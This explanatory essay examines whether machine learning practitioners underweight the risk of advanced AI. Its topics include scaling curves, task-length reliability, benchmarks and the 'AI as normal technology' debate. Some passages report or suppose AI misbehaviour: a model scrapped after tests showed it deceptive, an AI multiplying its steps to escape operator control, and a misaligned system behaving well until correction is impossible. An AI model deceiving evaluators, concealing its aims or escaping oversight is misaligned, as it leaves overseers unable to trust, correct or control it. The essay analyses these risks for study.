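# How machine learning practitioners judge the risk of advanced AI, and whether incremental work leads them to underweight it

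## What is claimed about practitioners and the question of success

Machine learning practitioners are people who build, train or study, for a living, computer systems that learn from examples instead of having every rule written by hand. They disagree widely about advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, including research. Some think it carries a large existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. Others find the idea remote from their work. A common explanation for the second group's calm is that practitioners spend their careers raising scores in small steps, on problems nobody ever finishes, and so rarely ask what would happen if the field as a whole succeeded.

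### A classifier at 95 percent

An engineer at a company that sells software to tomato growers might maintain an image classifier, a program that takes a photograph of a leaf and labels it either "healthy" or with the name of a disease. The company owns 100,000 photographs that plant pathologists have labelled. The engineer sets aside 10,000 and uses the rest for training.

The classifier is a neural network, a large circuit of simple numerical units with adjustable connections. In Martin Ford's interview chapter *Stuart J. Russell*, the Berkeley computer scientist explains that a learning algorithm trains the network by adjusting the strengths of the connections until the network tends to give correct predictions on the training examples. Practitioners call this supervised learning. It uses labelled examples to produce a rule for labelling new ones.

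The 10,000 photographs in reserve are the test set. The engineer never trains on them, so the classifier's score on them indicates how it will do on leaves from a customer's greenhouse. If it labels 9,400 correctly, its accuracy is 94 percent and its error rate is 6 percent. The engineer spends a month correcting bad labels and trying a larger network, and the classifier then labels 9,500 correctly. This one-point gain in accuracy cuts the errors by a sixth, from 600 to 500. The engineer ships the new version and starts working toward 96 percent. If several teams had competed on the same photographs under the same scoring rule, the photographs would have served as a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems for comparing systems.

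Nothing in that month's work would lead even a careful engineer to ask what would follow from success, because a leaf classifier with 100 percent accuracy would still only classify leaves. The question comes from the larger aim of the field whose tools the engineer uses. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes that aim as general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can quickly learn to perform well in any task environment where people can. As early as 1957, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that machines would "in a visible future" handle the same range of problems as the human mind.

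### Turing, Good and Russell

The question of success is what would happen if AI research achieved its long-term aim. Alan Turing answered it before the field had a name, in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. Once machine thinking had started, Turing said, it would probably not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another of Turing's 1951 warnings. Turing thought we would "feel greatly humbled" as a species even if we kept the machines subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments.

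The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, resulting in an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that some later quotations of the passage leave out. The blog post *Good 1964* reproduces the passage in full, along with Good's next remark, that it was curious how seldom anyone made this point outside science fiction. That remark is an early version of the complaint about practitioners,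 but Good's paper also opens by asserting that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

The philosopher David Chalmers later broke the argument into steps in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). In his version, there will be AI of human level; soon afterwards, AI more intelligent than any person; and soon after that, AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. Each step holds only in the absence of "defeaters", such as a disaster or a decision to stop. The steps are useful for judging practitioners who are calm about the risk, because a practitioner who has thought about it ought to be able to say which step fails, or why the last one would not be dangerous. Chalmers also reports that academics and AI researchers had mostly left the subject to internet forums and popular books, and guesses that its speculative flavour put them off.

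Anyone who studied AI from the mid-1990s on could have met the question in what became the standard textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig. Its 1994 edition has a section called "What if we do succeed?" In Quanta Magazine's interview *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell says he included it because people in AI "weren't really thinking about that very much". The researcher Hugo de Garis had raised the question earlier in "What if AI succeeds?", a 1989 *AI Magazine* article listed in the bibliography of *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

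Russell thinks the field failed to ask how people would keep power, indefinitely, over things more powerful than themselves. Human intelligence gives people power over other species, and the field is trying to build systems with more of it. Designers normally give a system a fixed objective and let it find the means. In Russell's view, a highly capable system with a slightly wrong objective is enough to cause a catastrophe, even if the system is neither conscious nor malicious, and people are bad at writing down completely what they want.

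Russell has given different explanations for why researchers failed to ask what would happen if they succeeded. He told Quanta Magazine, "Probably it was just too far away." In 2022 he wrote that the AI literature focuses on achieving success and seldom considers its consequences. In *Human Compatible*, which the Slate Star Codex *Book Review* quotes at length, he is harsher about researchers who deny that superhuman AI is possible at all. He attributes their denial to tribalism, the urge to defend the field against what sounds like an attack.

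Each of these explanations differs somewhat from the incremental habit, and they lead to different expectations. If the reason is that advanced AI is far off, concern should rise as it gets closer. If the reason is what journals and conferences publish, neglect could last until just before success. If the reason is tribalism, researchers would not neglect the question, because they would think about it and push back whenever a critic raised it. If the reason is the incremental habit, the calmest people should be those whose daily work is most like building the leaf classifier.

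The silence, whatever caused it, did not last. In January 2015 Russell drafted an open letter calling for research on keeping AI beneficial. Thousands signed, including leading researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft, and by the end of March about 300 research groups had applied for funding to do this research. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Dewey (2016) wrote that AI researchers have a duty to ensure the field's effects are good, and complained that some people had labelled their agenda "anti-AI". Signing a letter takes little effort and shows only that someone considered the question once. Still, researchers may no longer be neglecting the question, even if they were in 1994.

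### Four claims

The incremental explanation usually arrives as a single sentence. It contains four claims:

1. Practitioners seldom ask the question of success.
2. They hold the incremental view, on which AI work is continual small improvement and no problem is ever finished.
3. Neglecting the question and holding the incremental view lower their estimate of the risk.
4. The lower estimate is mistaken.

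Any of these claims can be true while the next is false. A doctoral student might never think past the next conference deadline, yet agree with John McCarthy, another founder of the field, that human-level AI depends on breakthroughs. McCarthy said in a 1977 interview that it would take "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and somewhere between five and 500 years. Such a student neglects the question of success without holding the incremental view.

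Suppose the leaf engineer does both and puts the risk very low. The engineer's stated reason is that present methods lack some basic ingredient of thought, and spending a weekend reading Good's paper does not change the engineer's mind. In that case the habit exists but has no effect on the estimate. Russell's position also suggests that someone can see progress as gradual and still be worried. He expects no single moment at which AI "exceeds human intelligence", because machine abilities are so uneven across tasks, but he still thinks the danger is grave.

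Or suppose the habit does lower the engineer's estimate from 10 percent to 2 percent, and 2 percent happens to be what the best available arguments support. The engineer would then have reached a good estimate through a bad way of thinking.

People who ask the question of success can also forecast AI progress badly. Good had asked it more seriously than almost any of his contemporaries, and he expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field, describes a more recent case. The researcher had always believed that some computational processes, once started, could steer the world beyond human control, but had also watched one AI technique after another mature into a "prosaic, bounded and clearly non-perilous technology" and expected language models to do the same. The researcher no longer expects this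 and is now "extremely concerned". Something close to the incremental view seems to have limited the researcher's concern, even though the researcher had considered success all along. One person's recollection after a change of mind is weak evidence about causes, but it suggests that a test of the hypothesis should not assume that thinking incrementally lowers concern only by keeping people from considering success.

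### What "underweight" requires

Practitioners underweight a risk if they give it less weight than the available arguments and evidence justify. Asking them what they think is therefore not enough to show that they underweight it, because their estimates must be compared with what the evidence supports. An engineer who puts the risk at 2 percent is too low by a factor of ten if the evidence supports 20 percent, but too high by a factor of twenty if it supports 0.1 percent.

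A person can also estimate a risk's probability correctly and still underweight it, by treating a 1 percent chance as zero in practice. Russell traces to the seventeenth-century philosopher Antoine Arnauld the rule that one should act on expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probability. Under that rule, a 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people counts as a loss of 80 million lives. Chalmers similarly argues that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion makes it worth thinking about what forms it might take and whether anyone can influence the outcome. An obvious objection is that, by this arithmetic, any sufficiently terrible story deserves attention, however thin the evidence. Somebody still has to show that the chance is one in a hundred and not one in a billion. Chalmers's conclusion is less vulnerable to this objection than most because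 he recommends only thinking about the possibility, which takes few resources.

To say that practitioners underweight the risk, one needs a correct weight to compare theirs with, and nobody can score forecasts of extinction against past cases. One can instead examine the steps of the argument, check how the same forecasters did on questions that events have since settled, or look to the judgement of well-informed people, though they don't agree on a figure. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts it at about 50 percent, but for smarter-than-human AI and without the ten-year limit. Franzen, a journalist, is more afraid of people using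 AI to oppress and kill other people. A practitioner whose estimate is 2 percent is well below Hubinger and Irving, but this shows only that they disagree, and Hubinger and Irving could be the ones who are wrong.

A milder criticism is that practitioners have not considered some arguments about risk, so their estimates don't account for them. This criticism can be made without knowing the correct level of risk, because it applies whether the estimates are too low, too high or right by luck. Evidence that practitioners have neglected an argument, taken alone, supports only this criticism.

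Behaviour is also a poor guide to how much risk practitioners see. The *Book Review* repeats a joke that in the 2010s sceptics and believers both wanted a couple of bright people to start on the problem, without panic or bans. When people with very different estimates recommend the same thing, their recommendations are weak evidence of their estimates. Opinion has since moved. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most capable systems.

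### Whose judgement

"Practitioner" covers people with quite different jobs. An engineer who applies methods that others invented and answers to customers may be right that their product threatens nobody. For that engineer, having no view about advanced AI is a bit like an electrician having no view about nuclear fusion.

Academic researchers choose their own problems, within the limits set by grants and reviewers, and some teach from the textbook that contains Russell's question. Those who worry about AI have different concerns. *Why They're Worried* (2023), based on interviews with signatories of that year's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, found serious concern throughout, but some of it was about today's systems and some about the far future. An academic who is alarmed about present-day AI may still put little weight on the risk of extinction.

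The hypothesis is hardest to apply to the staff of frontier companies, which train the most capable models. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind say openly that they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI of roughly human breadth, so their employees can hardly avoid the question of risk. They also see the evidence first. *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, published by The Information, reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it to be deceptive. Employees' salaries and shares also depend on the work going ahead. Some who are worried stay, including Hubinger, while others leave. Franzen describes the resignation from Anthropic of Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

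People at these companies often go into safety research because they are already worried, so a safety researcher's worry is weak evidence of what colleagues who train the models think. The *Personal Statement* is more informative because it describes a change of mind by someone who worked on making models reason better and learn from less data.

Each of the four claims needs different evidence. Published papers, and interviews in which people raise the subject unprompted, can show whether practitioners ask the question of success. Surveys are poor at this because they put the question in front of respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues, 2017), for example, included an excerpt of Russell's argument for respondents to judge. Practitioners' descriptions of their own work can help show whether they hold the incremental view, and comparing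 those descriptions with the mathematics of accuracy bears on whether the view is true. Showing that the habit lowers anyone's estimate requires an experiment, or at least a comparison of the same people before and after they consider the arguments, because people who are already calm may see no reason to ask. Whether the lower estimate is a mistake depends on the arguments themselves and on how accurate practitioners' past forecasts have been.

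## Why accuracy keeps rising without reaching 100 percent

The incremental view fairly describes the leaf engineer's year. Raising accuracy from 94 to 95 percent took a month, reaching 96 will probably take longer, and nobody at the company expects to reach 100. The mathematics of machine learning explains this pattern, but it also shows where the incremental view is a poor guide, because a tiny rise in accuracy on single steps can greatly lengthen the tasks a system can finish.

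### The scaling curve

When researchers train the same kind of model several times, using more computation each time, its test error usually falls along a smooth curve. A common formula for the curve is:

error = floor + a × (compute)^(−b)

Error is the share of test cases the model gets wrong. Compute is the amount of arithmetic that training takes, counted here in multiples of the smallest training run. The floor is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, and practitioners call the rest the reducible error. The constant a is the reducible error of the smallest run, where compute equals 1, and the exponent b sets how quickly extra compute shrinks it. Researchers find the floor, a and b by fitting the curve to completed runs, so the curve may not hold for much larger ones.

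Suppose a is 20 percent and b is 0.301. Ten raised to the power −0.301 is one half, so each tenfold rise in compute halves the reducible error. With a floor of 2 percent, four runs would go like this:

| Compute | Reducible error | Total error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 78% |
| 10 | 10% | 12% | 88% |
| 100 | 5% | 7% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 4.5% | 95.5% |

The first tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy by ten points and takes nine extra units. The last raises it by two and a half points and takes 900 extra units, so each point requires 400 times as much compute. No finite amount of compute brings the reducible error to zero. With no floor on the error, the classifier's accuracy would slowly approach 100 percent without reaching it, and with a floor of 2 percent it cannot pass 98 percent.

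Besides buying compute, engineers can use a better network design or cleaner training data, which can lower a or raise b. The resulting curve is better but has the same shape, so further gains still get harder to find.

Language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, follow similar curves. Researchers usually plot how much probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, rather than the share of wrong answers. The unpredictability of writing limits how high that probability can go, since no reader can always guess the next word.

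### What the floor consists of

Measured accuracy stays below 100 percent partly because some of the test labels are wrong. If the plant pathologists mislabelled 150 of the 10,000 test photographs, a classifier that identified every leaf correctly would score 98.5 percent. To score higher, it would have to reproduce some of the pathologists' mistakes.

Such mistakes can be common even in tests that experts write. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, and found 16 whose official answer was wrong or physically impossible. A perfect physicist would therefore have scored about 84 percent on those 99. The error rate across the whole exam may well be lower, because the review covered only text questions with one exact answer and several steps of physical reasoning, which are probably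 harder to write correctly than questions of fact.

Other cases have no single right answer. The same researchers dropped 11 more questions, some because they were ill-posed or contradicted themselves. Three described an imaginary universe whose rules were too loose to determine the answer. The equivalent in the greenhouse is a photograph from the first day of an infection, showing a brown spot that either of two diseases could cause. More training won't help, because the photograph doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

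Errors on rare cases belong to the floor only loosely, because more data could in principle reduce them. If a virus appears in three of the 90,000 training photographs, the classifier will probably miss it, but another 300 photographs of that virus would help. However, there are a great many kinds of rare cases, and collecting examples of one doesn't help with the others, so these errors look much like a floor to whoever is paying for the photographs.

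### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, 99 percent is two, and 99.9 percent is three, so each additional nine cuts failures to a tenth. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the computer vision team for Tesla's driver-assistance system, claimed in an October 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that every nine takes about the same amount of work. A demonstration that succeeds nine times in ten has covered only the first, and he estimated that his roughly five years at Tesla had covered two or three.

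Karpathy was therefore unimpressed by demonstrations. Once a product is in use, engineers discover pockets of bad behaviour and have to patch them one by one. He thought self-driving cars were still nowhere near finished. He expected the same slow work for AI software wherever mistakes have serious consequences, and this was one reason he expected AGI to take longer than many of his colleagues did.

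Karpathy's claim that each nine takes a constant amount of work seems more optimistic than the scaling curve, on which cutting the reducible error to a tenth takes about 2,100 times the compute in the worked example. Both can hold if compute budgets grow exponentially. A company whose compute rose tenfold every two years would halve its reducible error every two years and gain a nine in a little under seven years. Engineers can also gain nines in ways the curve leaves out, such as collecting more data from junctions where cars go wrong. Karpathy's claim is a rule of thumb from one industry, and the work per nine may differ in others. Still, someone who has spent five years on two or three nines has good reason to hold the incremental view.

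The second nine of accuracy (going from 90 to 99 percent) adds nine percentage points, the third adds 0.9 and the fourth adds 0.09. Progress therefore looks slower and slower in percentage points, even though the length of task a system can complete keeps growing as fast as before.

### What small gains do to long tasks

A leaf classifier makes one decision per photograph. An AI agent, which carries out a task through many actions such as editing files and running programs, has to get a whole sequence right. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that errors are independent of one another, and that a single error ruins the task because the agent never repairs it. The chance of completing n steps is then p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. Setting p^n equal to one half and solving for n gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

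n = ln 0.5 / ln p

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the length the agent completes four times in five.

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | about 7 | about 2 |
| 0.99 | about 69 | about 22 |
| 0.999 | about 693 | about 223 |

Each additional nine of accuracy, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent, adds fewer percentage points than the one before, but it lets a model complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. If the four runs in the scaling example had no error floor and their accuracy were the accuracy of a single step, they would complete half of all tasks of 3, 7, 14 and 27 steps, respectively. Each tenfold increase in compute would double the task length, so returns measured by length would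 not diminish.

An error floor would eventually stop this. If 2 percent of steps always failed, the agent could not complete more than 34 steps with even odds of success, however much compute it used. But this limit applies only to real failures. If the floor comes from a faulty answer key, the agent's answer is right and it can carry on to the next step.

Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same relation and argue that benchmarks made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. They also tested language models on a long task after giving them all the knowledge and planning it needed. Each model had a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and at every turn it was given some of the words and had to add their numbers to a running total. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns, even when the smaller ones were already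 close to perfect on a single turn. Adding up numbers is very different from most work, but the result shows that a test of single turns can miss a large difference between models.

The formula's assumptions fail in practice, which makes its estimates too low in some cases and too high in others. For example, errors often cluster in certain kinds of task. Suppose an agent meets ten equally common kinds of task, never errs on nine of them, and fails at 10 percent of steps on the tenth. Its average success per step is still 0.99, but it completes about 90 percent of 69-step tasks, rather than the half given by the formula, and about 90 percent of 693-step tasks. It nearly always fails at tasks of the tenth kind, and retrying rarely helps.

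Agents can also repair their errors. An agent with a step accuracy of 0.99 that notices and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes performs like one with an accuracy of 0.999 that fixes none, so it can handle tasks of 693 steps instead of 69. Programming suits this because agents can detect mistakes by running tests. Unrepaired mistakes can do more damage than the formula accounts for. Sinha and colleagues found that models became more likely to err when earlier turns contained their own errors. Making the models bigger did not fix this, but letting them reason at length before answering greatly reduced it.

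### How long a task AI systems can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled contractors attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed, though for some tasks it has to estimate the time. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. It measures the difficulty of tasks, and agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

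The original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is now doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

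Doubling every 3.6 months means growing about tenfold a year. If steps failed independently and agents never corrected their mistakes, that growth would add one more nine to the accuracy of each step every year, such as going from 99 to 99.9 percent. But agents may have improved partly by getting better at catching their mistakes, so the trend alone doesn't show how accurate a single step is.

METR's data also show that errors are far from independent. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success but only 25 minutes at 80 percent, according to figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The first is five and a half times the second, while the formula predicts a ratio of about three. Failures cluster on particular tasks, which explains at least some of the difference. METR found that, among tasks that take an expert between 90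 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length at any one time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Some tenfold increases are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between two-minute and half-hour tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so measuring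 in minutes makes some of the early growth look more impressive than it was.

Long tasks are also scarce. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's task set contained too few tasks that the model failed. This is saturation, which occurs when the best systems score so near the top of a benchmark that it can no longer distinguish between them.

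The longer tasks in the November update help with this, but most of their human times are estimates. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and results that a program can usually check, while much ordinary work has neither. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations for its own researchers, the staff found none of them useful. The models had still improved. Faisal reports that a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar", while Claude Opus 5.5 was borderline above it.

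Tests on real work give lower figures than METR's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI reported on 18 November 2026 that its agents completed unaided about 46 percent of the research tasks from its staff that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The agents therefore succeed about half the time on this work when a task would take a person a few hours, whereas on METR's tasks they do so when it would take about a week.

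The gap is wider at higher reliability. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at 80 percent success, estimates derived from METR's scale are 33 times the horizon on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times the horizon inside Google. Naam converted scores on a different index into METR's hours to get those estimates, which may account for some of the gap. Hong's results and OpenAI's own report show a gap in the same direction. Reading "a week" as a week of an employee's job therefore overstates what the models can do.

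### Two exams

Humanity's Last Exam shows how quickly scores on a benchmark can approach the maximum. Its makers wanted a harder test because language models had passed 90 percent on popular older ones, as they explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, and the final version has 2,500 questions. The organisers first tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). This selection partly explains the low initial scores.

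When the exam came out in early 2025, the leading models all scored below 10 percent, according to The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*. They also expressed high certainty in their answers while getting more than 80 percent wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. That model could use tools, so its score is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but tools alone are unlikely to explain a rise of more than 60 points. If wrong official answers were as common throughout the exam as among the 99 physics questions, a perfect candidate would score about 84 percent, and 74.2 percent would already be close to the maximum.

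High scores can also hide weaknesses. Russell gives an example in Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*. Programs routinely reached 98 percent on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs, while people who had trained for weeks on its categories scored about 95 percent. Researchers at MIT then found that in many cases a program did just as well when it was given only a few pixels from the edge of the picture and none of the object. It had learned which backgrounds go with which objects. Such a program could beat people on the benchmark and still fail on a photograph of a familiar object in an unfamiliar place.

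*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google researchers published in November, is designed to expose weaknesses. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When the models had to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8 percent. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, notes that the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4 percent.

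The drop is about what we would expect from four independent tries, which all succeed 85 to 92 percent of the time if each has a 96 to 98 percent chance of success. But visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Like the harder exam, Kelly and colleagues' test uses material chosen for its difficulty to machines. Each family started from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong, so a model that fails 14 percent of these families would not fail 14 percent of easy questions in general.

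Models also approach the maximum score on easy tests. The website for SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, used to say that ordinary people outperformed every model tested, but that statement is now crossed out.

Saturation may help sustain the incremental view. When models score near the maximum on a benchmark, researchers replace it with one that current models fail, and scores start again near the bottom. Someone who works on one benchmark after another always sees much room for improvement, even if each is far harder than the last. They can easily conclude that no problem is ever finished, though several are finished by the standard of a few years earlier.

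### When unreliable systems matter

How reliable a system needs to be depends on how much harm a failure does and on whether anyone can recognise a success. A self-driving car gets one attempt at each junction, and a mistake may kill somebody, which is why Karpathy's nines matter so much in that industry. A mathematician searching for a proof can tolerate many more failures. If an AI system finds the proof in 1 percent of independent attempts, 500 attempts have a more than 99 percent chance of producing it at least once, and a proof-checking program can pick it out from the failures.

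Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot measure how much better one is than another, because a small gain in score may reflect a huge gain in ability or almost none. Lewis adds that for a task like making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate would be transformative, and a higher one merely a bonus. Kelly and colleagues cite a case of this kind to explain why they wrote their exam. Models that still fail simple tasks have helped produce computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science's September 2026 report *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 AI agents found OpenAI's solution in 88 hours. Any mistakes the agents made along the way used time and electricity but do not appear in the checked proof.

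AI systems make errors and probably always will, but that doesn't mean they will never be consequential. People are unreliable too. The physicists and engineers who built the first nuclear weapons made errors every day, and they had colleagues, calculations and test explosions to catch them.

Practitioners who hold the incremental view can still reasonably reply that some dangerous acts are more like driving than like mathematics. An AI system that tried to escape its operators' control might have to get many steps right without being noticed and with no second attempt, in which case today's error rates would be a real protection. But that protection would weaken as accuracy improved. By the step formula, each further nine of accuracy would let such a system take about ten times as many steps before its first mistake became likely. Whether small improvements would give people enough warning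 to respond is a separate question.

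## Whether gradual progress makes advanced AI less dangerous

Practitioners who hold the incremental view can build an argument for calm on it. The argument needs four premises:

1. AI capabilities improve in small steps.
2. Organisations take up each improvement more slowly than researchers produce it.
3. Using an improved system reveals its faults while the damage is still small.
4. Companies, courts and regulators correct those faults before the next step.

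If all four premises hold, no single step should be catastrophic. The leaf classifier fits them well. If a new version mistakes sun scorch for blight, a few growers waste fungicide for a week and complain, and the engineer corrects the labels before the next release. A practitioner who expects AI as a whole to develop this way has answered the question of success, so that answer should be judged by whether its premises are true.

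### AI as normal technology

The fullest version of the argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They propose treating AI like electricity and other powerful general-purpose technologies. In a slide presentation with the same title, Narayanan divides AI's development and adoption into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as a code editor. Individuals learn to use the product, and finally organisations and laws adapt to it.

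Each stage can move only so fast, and the last may be the slowest because it often requires many people to act together. In a follow-up guide in September 2025, published in a newsletter also called AI as Normal Technology, the two note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise.

Their evidence comes largely from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) quotes it at length to dispute it. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Safety was a major reason. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.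 Self-driving cars improved through a loop of driving, collecting data and driving again, which took over two decades because safety limited how far each round could go. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, completed a similar loop in hours by playing chess against itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim about safety is that risks arise when someone deploys a system, so society has many chances to intervene. They put more faith in control than in alignment, which means giving a system the aims its developers intend. Control means limiting what the system can do whatever its aims are, for instance by auditing it before release and monitoring it afterwards. According to the AI as Normal Technology guide, control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

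Some readers took the essay for a prediction that AI progress would stall, and interest in it surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. Its two authors found this strange. They expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a weak release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. Their argument doesn't use the first premise and depends almost entirely on the second, so it doesn't support practitioners who are calm because benchmark scores rise a point at a time.

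### How fast gradual progress can go

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. In its reply to the essay, the group accepts that progress will be continuous. It compares exponential growth to the face of Mount Everest, where every point is barely higher than the point a millimetre away, but skiing down is still dangerous. Continuous progress rules out an overnight jump, but it doesn't guarantee enough time to react.

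The two sides also read the evidence on adoption differently. AI Futures Project writers think the boldest users determine how fast AI is adopted, and that hospitals buying sepsis software are among the most timid. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a tool is different from relying on it. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but much of that use was for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose one on a given day.

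These surveys counted different things, and neither measured how often doctors changed a treatment because of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to have the stronger argument about hospitals. But the AI Futures Project's scenario depends only on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military, and a hospital's caution doesn't slow an AI company that uses its own model to write its code.

*AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but argues that this does not make the technology normal. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* similarly argues that a continuous path over a few decades could still end in systems that replace people in much of what they do.

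Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that progress will stop before then. They argue that planning for that later world now would be as futile as trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project replies that people regularly regret leaving slow problems to their successors, and gives antibiotic resistance and public debt as examples. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about planning, their argument is a reason for calm only about the period they describe, because they don't estimate the risk from what comes afterwards.

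### Faults that stay hidden

Small improvements can also carry a system past a threshold. By the step formula, raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent increases the chance of completing a 500-step task from under 1 percent to about 60 percent. If the task is breaking into a company's network, the earlier model's failures would have given its operators little practice in dealing with a successful break-in.

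The third premise, that use reveals faults early, holds for faults that appear in ordinary use. The leaf classifier, for example, mislabels scorched leaves on the first sunny day. Other faults appear only when there is an opportunity. A bookkeeper who would steal only a sum large enough to retire on will handle petty cash honestly for ten years, and the employer will learn very little from those ten years. An AI system with the wrong objective could pose the same problem. If it can predict that its operators will retrain it for misbehaving, then behaving well serves its objective until the operators can no longer correct it.

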